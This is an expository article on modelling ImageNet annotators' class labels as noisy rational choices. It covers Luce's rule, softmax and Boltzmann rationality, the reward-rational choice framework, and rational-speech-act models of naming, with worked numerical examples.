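# Interpreting a classification label as a noisy rational choice among alternatives

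## Image labels and models of noisy choice

A classification dataset pairs each item, such as a photograph or a sentence, with a label naming the class the item is supposed to belong to. Researchers train classifiers on some of these pairs and test them on others. Many labels come from an annotator, a person who looked at the item and gave an answer. Users of a dataset usually treat that answer as a measurement of the item, with some error. It can also be read as a noisy choice, in which the annotator had several possible answers and picked the one that best served their purpose, or something close to it. Psychologists and economists have modeled such choices mathematically for decades, and machine learning researchers have borrowed the models to infer people's preferences from their behavior.

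Whether this interpretation suits a dataset depends on what its annotators did. ImageNet, a collection of photographs that became a standard test for computer vision, is a useful example because its makers documented the procedure in detail and its annotators did something rather different from picking a class.

### How ImageNet got its labels

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, took their classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms called synsets. Each synset stands for one concept and has a place in a hierarchy, where "husky" sits under "working dog" and "working dog" under "dog". WordNet has around 80,000 noun synsets, and the team wanted 500 to 1,000 clean images for most of them. By August 2014 the collection held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 synsets, according to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual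 Recognition Challenge*. The annual competition described in that paper made a smaller subset famous. From 2012 that subset had 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, with one label per image. The organisers chose the classes so that none is an ancestor of another in the hierarchy, but many are still closely related, including 120 breeds of dog.

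Once the classes were fixed, the team searched for pictures by sending each synset's synonyms to several image search engines. The engines returned at most a few hundred to a thousand images per query, so the team added queries that included words from higher up the hierarchy (for "whippet" they also tried "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, they had over 10,000 candidate images per synset on average. Most of these probably didn't match their synset. Deng and colleagues cite an average accuracy of around 10% for image search results, a figure from the paper on TinyImage, an earlier collection of 80 million very small pictures.

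Each ImageNet image had a label before anyone looked at it. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) calls this the proposed label, meaning the synset whose query retrieved the image. An image retrieved by the whippet query could enter the dataset only as a whippet.

The team then hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can post small paid tasks. Each worker saw the definition of one class, a link to Wikipedia and a set of candidate images, and had to say which images contained an object of that class. Tsipras and colleagues called this the CONTAINS task, and when they reran it, they published the page their workers saw. Workers had to pick which of 48 images "contain at least one object of type" Lhasa or Lhasa apso, the only class on the page, defined as a long-coated terrier raised in Tibet as a watchdog. They were told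 to tick an image regardless of occlusions, clutter or other objects in the scene, but to leave out drawings and paintings. They were also warned that blatantly incorrect answers might get their work rejected.

Deng and colleagues asked more than one worker about each image because they expected some workers to make mistakes or ignore the instructions, and found that even honest workers disagreed about fine distinctions. For example, when six workers judged three pictures for the class "Burmese cat", three accepted one picture, four accepted another, and all six accepted the last. The team therefore kept an image only if a "convincing majority" of workers accepted it, and they determined the majority needed for each class separately. They first had at least 10 workers vote on each image in an initial sample. They used those votes to build a table that gave the probability that an image was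 good for any tally of votes, and then collected votes on each remaining image until that probability passed a set threshold. Two votes in favour and none against gave a probability of 0.97 for "cat" but 0.83 for "Burmese cat". A third favourable vote raised these to 0.99 and 0.90.

An independent group checked the images of 80 synsets and found an average label precision of 99.7%, and Russakovsky and colleagues found only 5 errors in 1,500 of the competition's test images that they examined by hand. But a label counts as correct whenever its object is present, so a correctly labeled image can still show two or three of the listed classes.

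The votes also give each image a selection frequency, the share of annotators who select it as containing a given class. The three pictures in the Burmese cat example have selection frequencies of 0.50, 0.67 and 1. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues introduced the measure in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), when they repeated the whole procedure to build a new test set, on which classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy. Unlike the original vote, the measure requires sending every grid to a fixed number of annotators. With the nine annotators that Tsipras and colleagues used, the measured frequency of an image that half of all workers would accept has a standard error of about 0.17. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) remeasured selection frequencies with 40 annotators per grid, recruited in batches of ten on four different dates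 and times within a week, which reduces the error to about 0.08.

### Picking one class from several

Tsipras and colleagues built a shortlist for each image so that annotators could choose among classes, since untrained workers cannot be expected to search a list of 1,000 for every photograph. For each of 10,000 validation images, ten per class, they combined the existing ImageNet label with the top five predictions from each of ten image classifiers, which gave about 14 potential labels per image. Workers judged each potential label separately in the CONTAINS format, and the labels with high selection frequency, typically fewer than five per image, formed the core of the shortlist.

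A new group of annotators then saw each image with its shortlist. In this CLASSIFY task, they marked every label that matched a distinct object in the picture and named one label as the main object. If they could not decide between two labels for the same object, they had to pick the one they thought more likely. Nine annotators saw each image, at $0.08 per task. The team ran the task on the 6,761 images for which someone had found a label other than the original plausible.

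Tsipras and colleagues use the example of a photograph of a terrier with a soccer ball. In the CONTAINS task, a worker who sees the photograph in a grid for "Scotch terrier" may well tick it. The same worker may tick it again a day later in a grid for "toy terrier" and will have no reason to notice a conflict. The CLASSIFY task shows both names together and allows only one for the dog, so choosing "Scotch terrier" means passing over "toy terrier". Annotators settled on substantially fewer labels when they saw the candidates side by side. A CONTAINS tick records a preference for "yes" over "no" on a single class, whereas a CLASSIFY answer records a preference for one class over the others on the shortlist. ImageNet's published labels came from the CONTAINS task, but people often read them as if they had come from something like CLASSIFY.

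### Luce's rule

To say what either kind of answer reveals, one needs a model of how people choose when they do not choose perfectly. The standard one goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who published it in 1959. Call the answers that the annotator could give and actually considered the option set, S. Suppose each answer y has a positive number v(y), its strength. Luce's rule is that the annotator picks each option with probability equal to its strength divided by the total strength on offer:

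P(y | S) = v(y) / (sum of v(z) over all z in S)

Only relative strengths matter, since doubling every v leaves the probabilities unchanged. Dividing the probability of option a by that of option b cancels the total and leaves v(a)/v(b), whatever else S contains. The odds between two options therefore stay the same when other options are added or removed. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA.

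IIA also implies Luce's rule, provided that every option has some chance of selection. Let r be any option, and let v(y) be the odds of y against r when only those two are available. By IIA, the odds are the same in any larger set S that includes r, so P(y | S) equals v(y) times P(r | S). Since the probabilities must add up to one, P(r | S) is one over the sum of the strengths v, which gives Luce's rule. (If r is missing from S, one can add it and then remove it without changing the odds among the other options.) Accepting Luce's rule for human labelling therefore means accepting IIA, which people violate when options resemble each other. An obituary of Luce in Decision Science News describes his axiom as an intentionally simple theory that leaves out the similarity of items and the effects of context, so that its failures would show what needed adding.

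Strength is an abstract quantity, and the model becomes more useful once strength depends on a goal. Let utility, written u(y, x), be a number for how well answer y to item x serves whatever the annotator is after. Setting v(y) = exp(β u(y, x)) gives

P(y | x, S) = exp(β u(y, x)) / (sum of exp(β u(z, x)) over all z in S)

Machine learning researchers know this form as softmax. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) call a person who follows it Boltzmann-rational, after the physics distribution with the same form. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly choices depend on utility. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. In between, the odds of choosing a over b are exp(β times the utility of a minus the utility of b), so the person often chooses the worse option when the utilities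 are close and rarely does when they are far apart.

Suppose an annotator looks at a photograph of a Scotch terrier and chooses among "Scotch terrier", "toy terrier" and "soccer ball", with invented utilities of 2, 1 and 0. The probability of each label is its strength divided by the total of the three strengths. At β = 1 the strengths are exp(2) = 7.39, exp(1) = 2.72 and exp(0) = 1, which add up to 11.11, so the annotator chooses "Scotch terrier" with probability 0.67. At β = 3 the strengths are exp(6) = 403.4, exp(3) = 20.1 and exp(0) = 1, which add up to 424.5, and the probability of "Scotch terrier" rises to 0.95.

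| Option | Utility | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotch terrier | 2 | 0.665 | 0.950 |
| toy terrier | 1 | 0.245 | 0.047 |
| soccer ball | 0 | 0.090 | 0.002 |

The annotator has the same goal and sees the same picture in both columns, but misses the best option in a third of the answers at β = 1 and in only one in twenty at β = 3. The example also satisfies IIA. Removing "soccer ball" changes the probabilities at β = 1 to 0.731 and 0.269, but the odds between the two terriers stay at 2.72 to 1.

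The softmax formula follows from assuming that people always choose what seems best to them at the moment. Suppose the annotator's momentary impression of each option y is β u(y, x) plus a random error, and the annotator picks the option with the highest impression. Let the errors be independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability that an error falls below e is exp(−exp(−e)). (Economists call the resulting model the multinomial logit, and the lecture slides *Discrete Choice Modeling* present it with this error.) If option a's error is e, the annotator picks a whenever each rival z has an error below e + β u(a, x) − β u(z, x). Because the errors are independent, the probability of this is a product of terms of the form exp(−exp(…)), which equals the exponential of a single sum. Averaging over e gives exp(β u(a, x)) divided by the sum of exp(β u(z, x)) over the option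 set, which is the softmax formula. In units of utility, the errors have a standard deviation of about 1.28/β, so a high β means small errors. With normally distributed errors, as in an older model by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, the formula no longer holds exactly.

This derivation does not specify what the error is. An annotator may have seen the picture unclearly or clicked the wrong label, or annotators may differ in stable ways, such as how much they know about dogs. Labelling data make these possibilities harder to tell apart, because a selection frequency is the share of different people who chose a label, each answering once. If Luce's probability describes one person, measuring it would require showing the same annotator the same picture many times.

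### What a label could reveal about the annotator

Jeon and colleagues use the model in reverse. They start from an observed choice and work out which goals would have made it likely, so that a robot can learn what a person wants from a comparison, a correction or even a press of the off switch. If a label is also a noisy rational choice among alternatives, the same method could in principle be used to learn about the person who gave it.

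A label may show what the annotator intended, but "intent" can mean several things. It can mean what the annotator believed about the image, such as that the dog is a Lhasa apso. Dataset users generally hope to learn this belief, and they do so most directly when the annotator understood the question as they did and tried to answer it correctly.

Intent can also mean how the annotator read the instructions. For example, a worker shown a grid of images for the class "nail", meaning the metal fastener, might skip the definition and tick pictures of fingernails. The worker may have seen every picture accurately and answered carefully, so a tick that is wrong for the intended class can still correctly identify a fingernail. Inferring from that tick that the worker mistook a finger for a piece of hardware would be wrong.

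The same two answers can also have different utilities depending on what the annotator wanted from the task. Workers in the study by Tsipras and colleagues earned $0.20 for a grid of 48 images and knew that the team could reject bad work. A worker might want to be accurate, to finish quickly, to avoid rejection, or some mixture of these.

A single tick can fit all of these accounts. Suppose a worker ticks a picture of another long-haired breed in the Lhasa apso grid. The worker may believe the dog is a Lhasa apso, may know it isn't but take the question to cover any dog that looks similar, or may have no view and tick because missing a dog seemed more likely to get the work rejected than ticking an extra one. The usual quality checks do not separate these cases either. Tsipras and colleagues included in each grid at least five control images that ImageNet already listed under the class in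 question, and discarded grids in which a worker had selected fewer than 40% of them. They also discarded all the work of ten workers who had repeatedly missed most of the controls. Together, these checks removed 3,617 of 35,406 completed grids, about a tenth. Some of those workers were probably careless, but a conscientious worker who did not know the breed or had misunderstood the question would have failed the same check.

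## Writing a class label as a reward-rational choice

We can separate the possible reasons for a tick only if we know what else the worker could have answered and what each answer would have achieved. Jeon and colleagues ask the same two things about people who teach a robot. The person never writes down the reward function r, so the robot has to infer it from what they do. This function scores each trajectory (a course of action over a fixed period) by how well it suits what the person wants.

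### Option sets, groundings and updates

An act is a choice only relative to a set of options. Sometimes the person choosing sees the whole set, as when they are shown two trajectories and asked which is better. More often the observer has to guess what the options were. For someone who switches a robot off, they are "off" and "do nothing". For someone who demonstrates a task, the model treats every other trajectory they could have demonstrated as an option. Jeon and colleagues warn that an observer who guesses the wrong option set may infer the wrong reward.

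The reward function scores trajectories, but most acts are not trajectories. A grounding therefore maps each option to the trajectory it leads to, or to a probability distribution over trajectories. "Off" maps to the robot's path so far followed by standing still, and "do nothing" maps to the path the robot was going to take. An instruction such as "Do not go over the water" maps to all the trajectories that avoid the water, each equally likely. The person chooses option c from the set C with probability P(c | r, C), given by the softmax formula. The utility of c is R(c), the average reward under r of the trajectories c maps to. The robot starts with a probability P(r) for each candidate reward function and updates it by Bayes' rule, so P(r | c) is proportional to P(c | r, C) times P(r).

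Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug and its owner switches it off. Before the switch was pressed, the robot assigned equal probability to two reward functions. Under one, the owner cares about the rug, and stopping is worth 1 more than carrying on. Under the other, the owner wants the robot to reach the far side, and stopping is worth 1 less. With β = 2, the owner would press the switch with probability 0.88 in the first case and 0.12 in the second, so the robot now assigns 88% probability to the owner caring about the rug. With β = 0, the owner would be equally likely to press the switch in either case, so the robot's probabilities would not change.

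When β is very large, the owner always picks a best option, and the update becomes a set of inequalities. The robot keeps only those r for which R(c) is at least R(d) for all d in C. Inequalities are easier to compute with, but a single mistake by the owner permanently eliminates the true reward function.

The same model is still widely used. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls it the standard model of human decisions in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train language models on people's comparisons of outputs. The paper also objects that a fixed β treats every departure from the best option as uniform random noise, when some departures are systematic. For example, an annotator might call every toy terrier a Scotch terrier. Lowering β would predict more scattered answers, but this annotator's answers are consistent, so the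 error has to be modeled as a mistaken belief.

### The formula as the choice of someone who settles for less

Assuming Gumbel-distributed errors is one way to derive the softmax formula. Jeon and colleagues derive it without any assumption about errors. They start from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough. In their version, the chooser's average utility is ε below the best available.

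Many patterns of choice give the same average utility. In the earlier example, the utilities were 2 for "Scotch terrier", 1 for "toy terrier" and 0 for "soccer ball", and the average was 1.575. An annotator could reach that average by answering "Scotch terrier" 57.5% of the time and "toy terrier" otherwise, or by answering "Scotch terrier" about 79% of the time and "soccer ball" otherwise. Jeon and colleagues pick the pattern with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, because any other pattern would build in information the observer does not have.

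To find it, maximize −(sum of p(y) log p(y)) subject to two constraints: the probabilities add up to one, and the average utility equals the best utility minus ε. Give the constraints the multipliers λ and β. Setting the derivative with respect to each p(y) to zero gives

−log p(y) − 1 + λ + β u(y) = 0

so p(y) = exp(λ − 1) × exp(β u(y)). The first factor is the same for every option, and since the probabilities add up to one, it must be one over the sum of the exponentials. The result is the softmax formula, and β is whatever value produces the shortfall ε. In the terrier example a shortfall of 0.425 corresponds to β = 1, a shortfall of 0.052 to β = 3, and a shortfall of 1 to β = 0, or random choice. Larger shortfalls need a negative β, which makes the chooser favor bad options, up to a maximum of 2 for someone who always picks the worst. (The formula printed in the paper for this maximum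 subtracts in the wrong order and gives a negative number.)

Jeon and colleagues conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent. That seems too strong a claim about Simon's idea of satisficing, because a person who accepts anything above a threshold never accepts something below it, whereas softmax gives every option some chance of being chosen. The derivation supports the weaker claim that softmax is the least committal model for an observer who knows the utilities and the average shortfall but nothing else about how the person chooses. Someone who downloads a labeled dataset usually doesn't know the utilities or the average shortfall.

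### A row for class labels

Jeon and colleagues tabulate the option set and grounding for ten kinds of feedback: comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, improvements, switching off, language, proxy rewards, reward and punishment, the initial state of the environment, and credit assignment, in which a person picks the best segment of a trajectory. Class labels are not among them. Language is the closest, since it also involves choosing among words, but those words are instructions, whereas a label describes a picture.

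Two related papers come close, but neither models the choice of a class label. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) restates the formalism and calls the options "labels", but these are signals such as "stop" and "continue". *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) models a human labeller who picks the option with the highest utility, subject to Gumbel errors, and who may also reject all the options. However, these options are a language model's responses to a prompt.

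Jeon and colleagues suggest handling new kinds of feedback by working out the options and then what each one leads to. The lower two rows of the table apply this method to the ImageNet tasks. Those two rows do not come from the literature.

| Act | Option set | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Switching a robot off | "off", "do nothing" | "off": the robot stays where it is; "do nothing": it carries on |
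| Naming the main object (CLASSIFY) | the classes on the shortlist that the annotator considers | class y: right if the main object is a y, otherwise wrong |
| Judging one class (CONTAINS) | tick, leave blank | tick: right if the picture contains the class; blank: right if it does not |

The labelling rows differ from the robot row in what the observer is trying to infer. The robot's owner knows what stopping will do, and the robot infers how much the owner values it. An annotator often does not know which answer is right, and the dataset's users usually take the goal for granted and try to infer what the annotator believed. The grounding therefore has to depend on the annotator's beliefs. It maps "husky" to a right answer with the probability the annotator assigns to the dog being a husky. An answer now depends on both a belief and a goal, and the observer may not know either one.

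The closest precedent is *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021), which studies people making yes-or-no decisions without knowing the truth, such as a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let q be the probability that "yes" is right, c the loss from a wrong "yes" and 1 − c the loss from a wrong "no". The doctor minimizes expected loss by answering "yes" whenever q is at least c. An observer who knows q for each patient can then estimate c from the value of q at which the answers switch. Patients whose condition is obvious don't help with the estimate, because the doctor makes the right decision about them whatever c is.

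Laidlaw and Russell's decision maker follows the threshold exactly. A noisy version for the CONTAINS task follows from the expected costs, which are c(1 − q) for a tick and (1 − c)q for a blank. The tick is therefore better by q − c, and softmax gives

P(tick) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(q − c)))

At β = 10, a worker who thinks there is a 40% chance that the dog is a Lhasa apso ticks with probability 0.27 if both mistakes are equally bad (c = 0.5), and 0.73 if missing a Lhasa apso is worse than ticking wrongly (c = 0.3). Laidlaw and Russell can recover c because they assume that the observer knows the probabilities behind each decision, but the user of a labeled dataset is usually trying to learn q.

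Most statistical methods for crowdsourced labels do not model the annotator's beliefs or goals. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) reviews these methods, many of which build on the Dawid–Skene model. That model assigns each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each response to each true class, and estimates the matrices and the true classes together. A choice model also implies a confusion matrix, which can be computed by averaging its probabilities over all the images of a class. Unlike a confusion matrix measured in one task, a choice model predicts how the same annotator would answer if the pay or the candidate labels changed, though these predictions may be wrong. It can also use far fewer parameters, since a full confusion matrix for 1,000 classes has 999,000 free entries per annotator.

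### What an annotator can evaluate

The table grounds a label in the claim "this image shows y". One could instead ground it in the payment for the answer, or in the behavior of a system trained on the label.

An annotator is in a good position to judge the claim because they have the picture, a definition of the class and whatever they know about dogs. Nobody tells them afterwards whether they were right, but the model requires only that they have some idea of how likely each answer is to be right.

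Payment is harder to judge one answer at a time. Tsipras and colleagues paid a fixed amount for each task they accepted, whatever the answers, so one answer could pay better than another only by carrying a lower risk of rejection. A worker can see that ticking a truck in a Lhasa apso grid is risky, but can hardly tell how much the risk differs between two similar breeds. If both breeds seem equally safe, their utilities are equal and the model predicts that the worker is equally likely to choose either. If the worker instead expects the team to reject wrong answers, the answer most likely to be right is also the safest, and payment favors the same answer as the claim does. Any further aim, such as finishing quickly, would add a term to the utility.

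Grounding a label in the trained system is the most literal translation of Jeon and colleagues' framework, which grounds every choice in behavior. It resembles their treatment of proxy rewards, in which an engineer writes a reward function for a robot and tends to pick one that produces good behavior in the training environments. The engineer can run the robot and watch, but an ImageNet worker had no classifier to observe, and the effect of one label among more than a million would be unpredictable and probably close to zero. With all the utilities nearly equal, softmax predicts nearly random answers at any moderate β. The workers' votes were far more orderly. For example, all six workers accepted one of the Burmese cat pictures, which would happen once in 64 times if each had tossed a coin. Annotators can act on any hopes they have for the finished system only by trying to give the right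 label.

### From belief to choice

If annotators judge the claim, their beliefs determine the utilities. Let b(y) be the probability that the annotator gives to y being the right class, and count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The expected utility of answering y is then b(y) × 1 + (1 − b(y)) × 0, which is just b(y). The choice probabilities are a softmax of belief:

P(y) = exp(β b(y)) / (sum of exp(β b(z)) over all z in S)

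*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) uses the general form of this model, a softmax over expected utilities computed from the chooser's own beliefs, to study the decisions of language models. In the limit of large β, the annotator always picks the class they think most probable, which is also what textbook decision theory recommends when all mistakes are equally bad. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) defines the best decision as the one with the lowest expected cost, and allows decisions other than choosing a class, such as abstaining.

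A second version comes from the psychology of perception. McClelland (2013), in *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks*, defines the support for a hypothesis as its prior probability times the probability of the evidence if it were true. Dividing by the total support of all hypotheses gives Bayes' formula, and McClelland points out that it has the same form as Luce's rule, with support as the strength. To make choices sharper or more random, he takes the logarithm of the support, divides it by a "temperature" T and applies softmax. With β = 1/T, this amounts to setting the utility equal to log b(y). Since exp(β log b) equals b raised to the power β, the choice probabilities are

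P(y) = b(y)^β / (sum of b(z)^β over all z in S)

At β = 1, the annotator gives each answer with probability equal to their belief that it is right, which is called probability matching. At high β, they always pick the class they think is most likely.

An annotator might give probability 0.7 to "Scotch terrier", 0.2 to "toy terrier" and 0.1 to "Lhasa apso". In the first version, with β = 5, the strengths are exp(3.5) = 33.1, exp(1) = 2.72 and exp(0.5) = 1.65. Dividing each by their sum, 37.5, gives choice probabilities of about 0.88, 0.07 and 0.04. In the second version, with β = 2, the strengths are the squares 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.54, gives about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02.

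| Class | Belief | Utility is belief, β = 1 | Utility is belief, β = 5 | Utility is log belief, β = 1 | Utility is log belief, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scotch terrier | 0.7 | 0.464 | 0.884 | 0.700 | 0.907 |
| toy terrier | 0.2 | 0.281 | 0.073 | 0.200 | 0.074 |
| Lhasa apso | 0.1 | 0.255 | 0.044 | 0.100 | 0.019 |

A given β means different things in the two versions, because they measure utility in different units. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that even within one version, repeated labels determine only the product of β and the gap in quality between two options, not β itself. In the first version, with only two classes, beliefs of 0.75 and 0.25 at β = 5 produce the same choices as beliefs of 0.625 and 0.375 at β = 10. An experimenter can get around this by setting the gap. In one dataset that the paper analyzes, the experimenter chose the angles of two rotated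 bars, and 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which bar was closer to a target angle. This solution isn't available for a photograph of a terrier, because nobody sets the gap between the possible labels.

The versions differ most when the annotator is nearly sure. In the first, the odds of choosing class c over class c′ are exp(β(b(c) − b(c′))). Two beliefs can differ by at most 1, so the odds cannot exceed exp(β), which is about 148 to 1 at β = 5. In the second, the odds are (b(c)/b(c′))^β, which has no upper limit. An annotator who is certain of the answer always gives it in the second version. In the first, with β = 5, the probability of giving it is 0.987 with three options but only 0.13 with 1,000, because the 999 wrong answers each have a weight of 1 and the right answer has a weight of 148. A person who is sure they are looking at a Scotch terrier would not call it something else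 seven times out of eight. The first version is therefore believable for long lists only if the annotator considers few of the classes or if β is higher. With 1,000 options, a β of 9.9 would raise the probability to 0.95.

The two versions also treat unlikely classes differently. The first depends only on the difference between two beliefs, so at β = 5 it gives odds of 1.65 to 1 both for beliefs of 0.55 and 0.45 and for beliefs of 0.11 and 0.01. Probability matching, the second version, gives 1.22 to 1 for the first pair and 11 to 1 for the second. It has the opposite weakness from the first version. It gives no chance to an answer that the annotator believes impossible, even though annotators sometimes click the wrong button.

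Only the first version is strictly a reward-rational choice. Jeon and colleagues average the reward over an option's outcomes. If a right answer earns a fixed reward and a wrong one a fixed penalty, this average increases linearly with the probability of being right, so log b(y) cannot be the expected utility of answering y. The second formula makes more sense as a description of noise in the belief itself.

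Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014), in *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, give this interpretation some support. They modeled people who had to locate a target from an unreliable cue and a picture of where targets tend to appear. They found that when people have noisy beliefs, or work from a few random samples of their beliefs, their choices are distributed roughly as the belief raised to a power. Labels can behave similarly. Suppose the annotator above forms three independent impressions of the dog, each favoring a class with the probability the annotator assigns it, and names the class that comes up most often, or one at random if all three differ. The answers then have probabilities of 0.81, 0.13 and 0.06, close to the 0.81, 0.14 and 0.05 given by the second formula with β = 1.4. A single impression would give probability matching.

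### Whether people match their beliefs

Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who wants to be right. By their own beliefs, the annotator above would be right 70% of the time by always answering "Scotch terrier" and 54% of the time by matching. People still come close to matching in some experiments. In a forecasting task described in *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024), average behavior lay between pure matching and the best strategy. This would correspond to a β somewhat above 1 in the second formula.

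Murray, Patel and Yee (2015), in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*, tested for matching by showing people exactly the same trials twice. Someone who matches beliefs of 0.7 and 0.3 gives the same answer both times in only 58% of cases (0.49 plus 0.09), whereas someone who always picks the likelier answer repeats it unless something other than the picture has changed their belief. The observers judged the order in which a faint black spot and a faint white spot appeared in visual noise. Three practised observers, with almost 10,000 trials each, were more consistent on hard trials than matching allows. Twenty-one inexperienced observers did not fit pure matching either, but their answers were compatible with matching plus additional perceptual noise.

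Murray and colleagues suggest that matching is more likely when people see something clearly but it could belong to more than one category. They mention an experiment in which listeners could hear the pitch of sounds well but the two categories overlapped, and a matching model seemed to fit. A sharp photograph of an unfamiliar terrier is arguably more like those sounds than like a faint spot, and most annotators are closer to the inexperienced observers than to the practised ones. The second formula with β near 1 could therefore still be right for exactly those images on which annotators disagree. We can't tell from ImageNet's votes, because they include only one answer per worker.

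## What an annotator may be trying to achieve

So far, the utility of an answer has come from the annotator's belief that it is right. Annotators may care about other things too, and the same beliefs can then lead to a different label. Suppose an annotator looks at a photograph of a dalmatian with faint spots. They are certain it shows a dog, and 90% sure the dog is a dalmatian rather than a pointer. The table lists four goals this annotator might have, each with a utility to use in the softmax formula.

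| Goal | Utility of answer y | Label for the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Being correct | belief that y is right | "dog" or "animal" |
| Informing a listener | log of the probability that a listener who hears y picks the right picture, minus the cost of saying y | "dalmatian" if there are other dogs to confuse it with, otherwise "dog" |
| Being paid for agreement | payment times the probability that the answer key, or another annotator, also has y | "pointer", if most others will say so |
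| Giving a personal judgement | how well y fits the annotator's own standard | "frightening" from one annotator, "not frightening" from another |

If the annotator only wants to be correct, "animal" and "dog" are the safest answers, because neither can be wrong. With "animal", "dog" and "dalmatian" on offer and β = 5, the choice probabilities are about 0.38, 0.38 and 0.23. ImageNet's competition classes avoid this problem because none is an ancestor of another. But people are often specific when they name things freely, which a wish to be correct doesn't explain.

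### Choosing a word for a listener

The rational speech act model, or RSA, explains specific names by assuming that a speaker wants a listener to identify something. The speaker imagines a literal listener, who hears a word w and thinks every object that fits the word equally likely. Let L(o | w) be the probability that this listener gives to the intended object o. Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2019), in *When redundancy is useful*, give the speaker a utility that amounts to

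U(w, o) = a log L(o | w) − k c(w)

and let the speaker choose each word with probability proportional to exp(U). The cost c(w) is higher for words that take more effort to produce, and the weights a and k set how much informativeness and cost matter. If a = 1 and all words cost the same, the speaker follows Luce's rule with L as the strength.

Suppose the dalmatian appears beside a greyhound and a squirrel. "Animal" fits all three pictures, so L is 1/3. "Dog" fits two, so L is 1/2, and "dalmatian" fits only one, so L is 1. Let a be 2 and let the length penalty be 0.1 per letter. The strength of "dog" is then (1/2)² × exp(−0.3) = 0.185, and the strengths of "animal" and "dalmatian" are 0.061 and 0.407. If the other two pictures show a shirt and a cookie, all three words fit only the dalmatian, so their strengths differ only because of their length.

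| Word | Beside a greyhound and a squirrel | Beside a shirt and a cookie |
|---|---|---|
| animal | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| dog | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| dalmatian | 0.62 | 0.24 |

Graf, Degen and colleagues (2016), in *Animal, dog, or dalmatian?*, tested which names people choose for objects. They recruited 56 English speakers on Mechanical Turk and paired them to play a chat game. Both players saw the same three pictures, but only one player, the speaker, saw a green box marking the target. The speaker had to get the other player, the listener, to select it. Each pair went through 36 targets, four from each of nine domains such as dogs. For a dog target, the other two pictures were another dog and a different kind of animal, two animals that weren't dogs, one animal and one unrelated object, or two unrelated objects.

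Speakers preferred the specific name when another dog was present and "dog" when there wasn't one. They rarely typed "animal", even when it would have been enough. They used short specific names more readily than long ones, choosing "pug" over "dog" more often than "chihuahua" over "dog". Degen and colleagues ran the game again with 58 new pairs and analyzed 1,872 answers. Fewer than 2% used a word at the level of "animal". Even when the target needed a specific name, 28% of speakers' answers stayed at the level of "dog". Most of these added a description, but 6% of answers used the plain word alone.

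The simple model predicts far too much use of "animal", with a probability of 0.32 in the example. Graf and colleagues improved on it by dropping the assumption that a word either fits a picture or doesn't. They asked another 240 people to rate how typical each picture was of each word, on a slider from 0 to 1, and had the model's listener weight each picture by exp(rating). A dalmatian might get 0.95 as a dog but only 0.85 as an animal. If the other two objects are unrelated and rated 0, L is 0.564 for "dog" and 0.539 for "animal". The best-fitting informativeness weight was 10.8, which turns this small gap into odds of 1.6 to 1 in favor of "dog", before accounting for word length.

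The revised model's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the proportions in the four kinds of context and at 0.79 with those for individual targets, though it still predicted "animal" more often than people typed it. Degen and colleagues got similar fits of 0.95 and 0.86. Their best informativeness weight was 19.8, but they only allowed values up to 20, so the best value may be higher. The weight shows that informativeness mattered a lot in the game, but it doesn't reliably measure how rational the speakers were.

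People may also say "dog" because they think of it first. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) separates this from cost. A speaker who optimizes harder avoids costly words more, but has no reason to rely more on words that come to mind easily. Ease of recall therefore multiplies a word's strength as a factor outside the exponential. If "dog" comes to mind twice as easily as "dalmatian", its odds double at every β, whereas a cost difference that doubles the odds at β = 1 would multiply them by 32 at β = 5. An annotator who picks from a printed list doesn't have to recall the words, so the advantage of being easy to recall should shrink.

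### Informing someone who has not seen the picture

Dataset annotators usually have no partner trying to pick one of three pictures. Bracha and Chechik (2018), in *Informative Object Annotations Tell Me Something I Don't Know*, imagine instead a listener who knows which labels tend to occur together in a collection but has not seen this image. A good label removes much of the listener's uncertainty about all the other labels. They measure that uncertainty by its entropy, H, and score a label y for image x as

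score(y, x) = p(y | x) × (H(all labels) − H(all labels, given that y is true))

where p(y | x) is a classifier's confidence that y is correct. They used a vocabulary of 765 labels, which has far too many combinations to count, so they approximated the entropy with a tree that links each label directly to only a few others.

For a photograph of an airplane, "vehicle" scored 41.0 and "airplane" scored 52.2, and the classifier was fully confident in both. "Airliner" scored 46.7. Dividing that score by the classifier's confidence in the label, 0.9, gives 51.9, so "airliner" would have been about as informative to the listener as "airplane". It scored lower because the classifier was less certain of it. For the same reason, "dog" can score higher than "dalmatian" for the photograph with faint spots.

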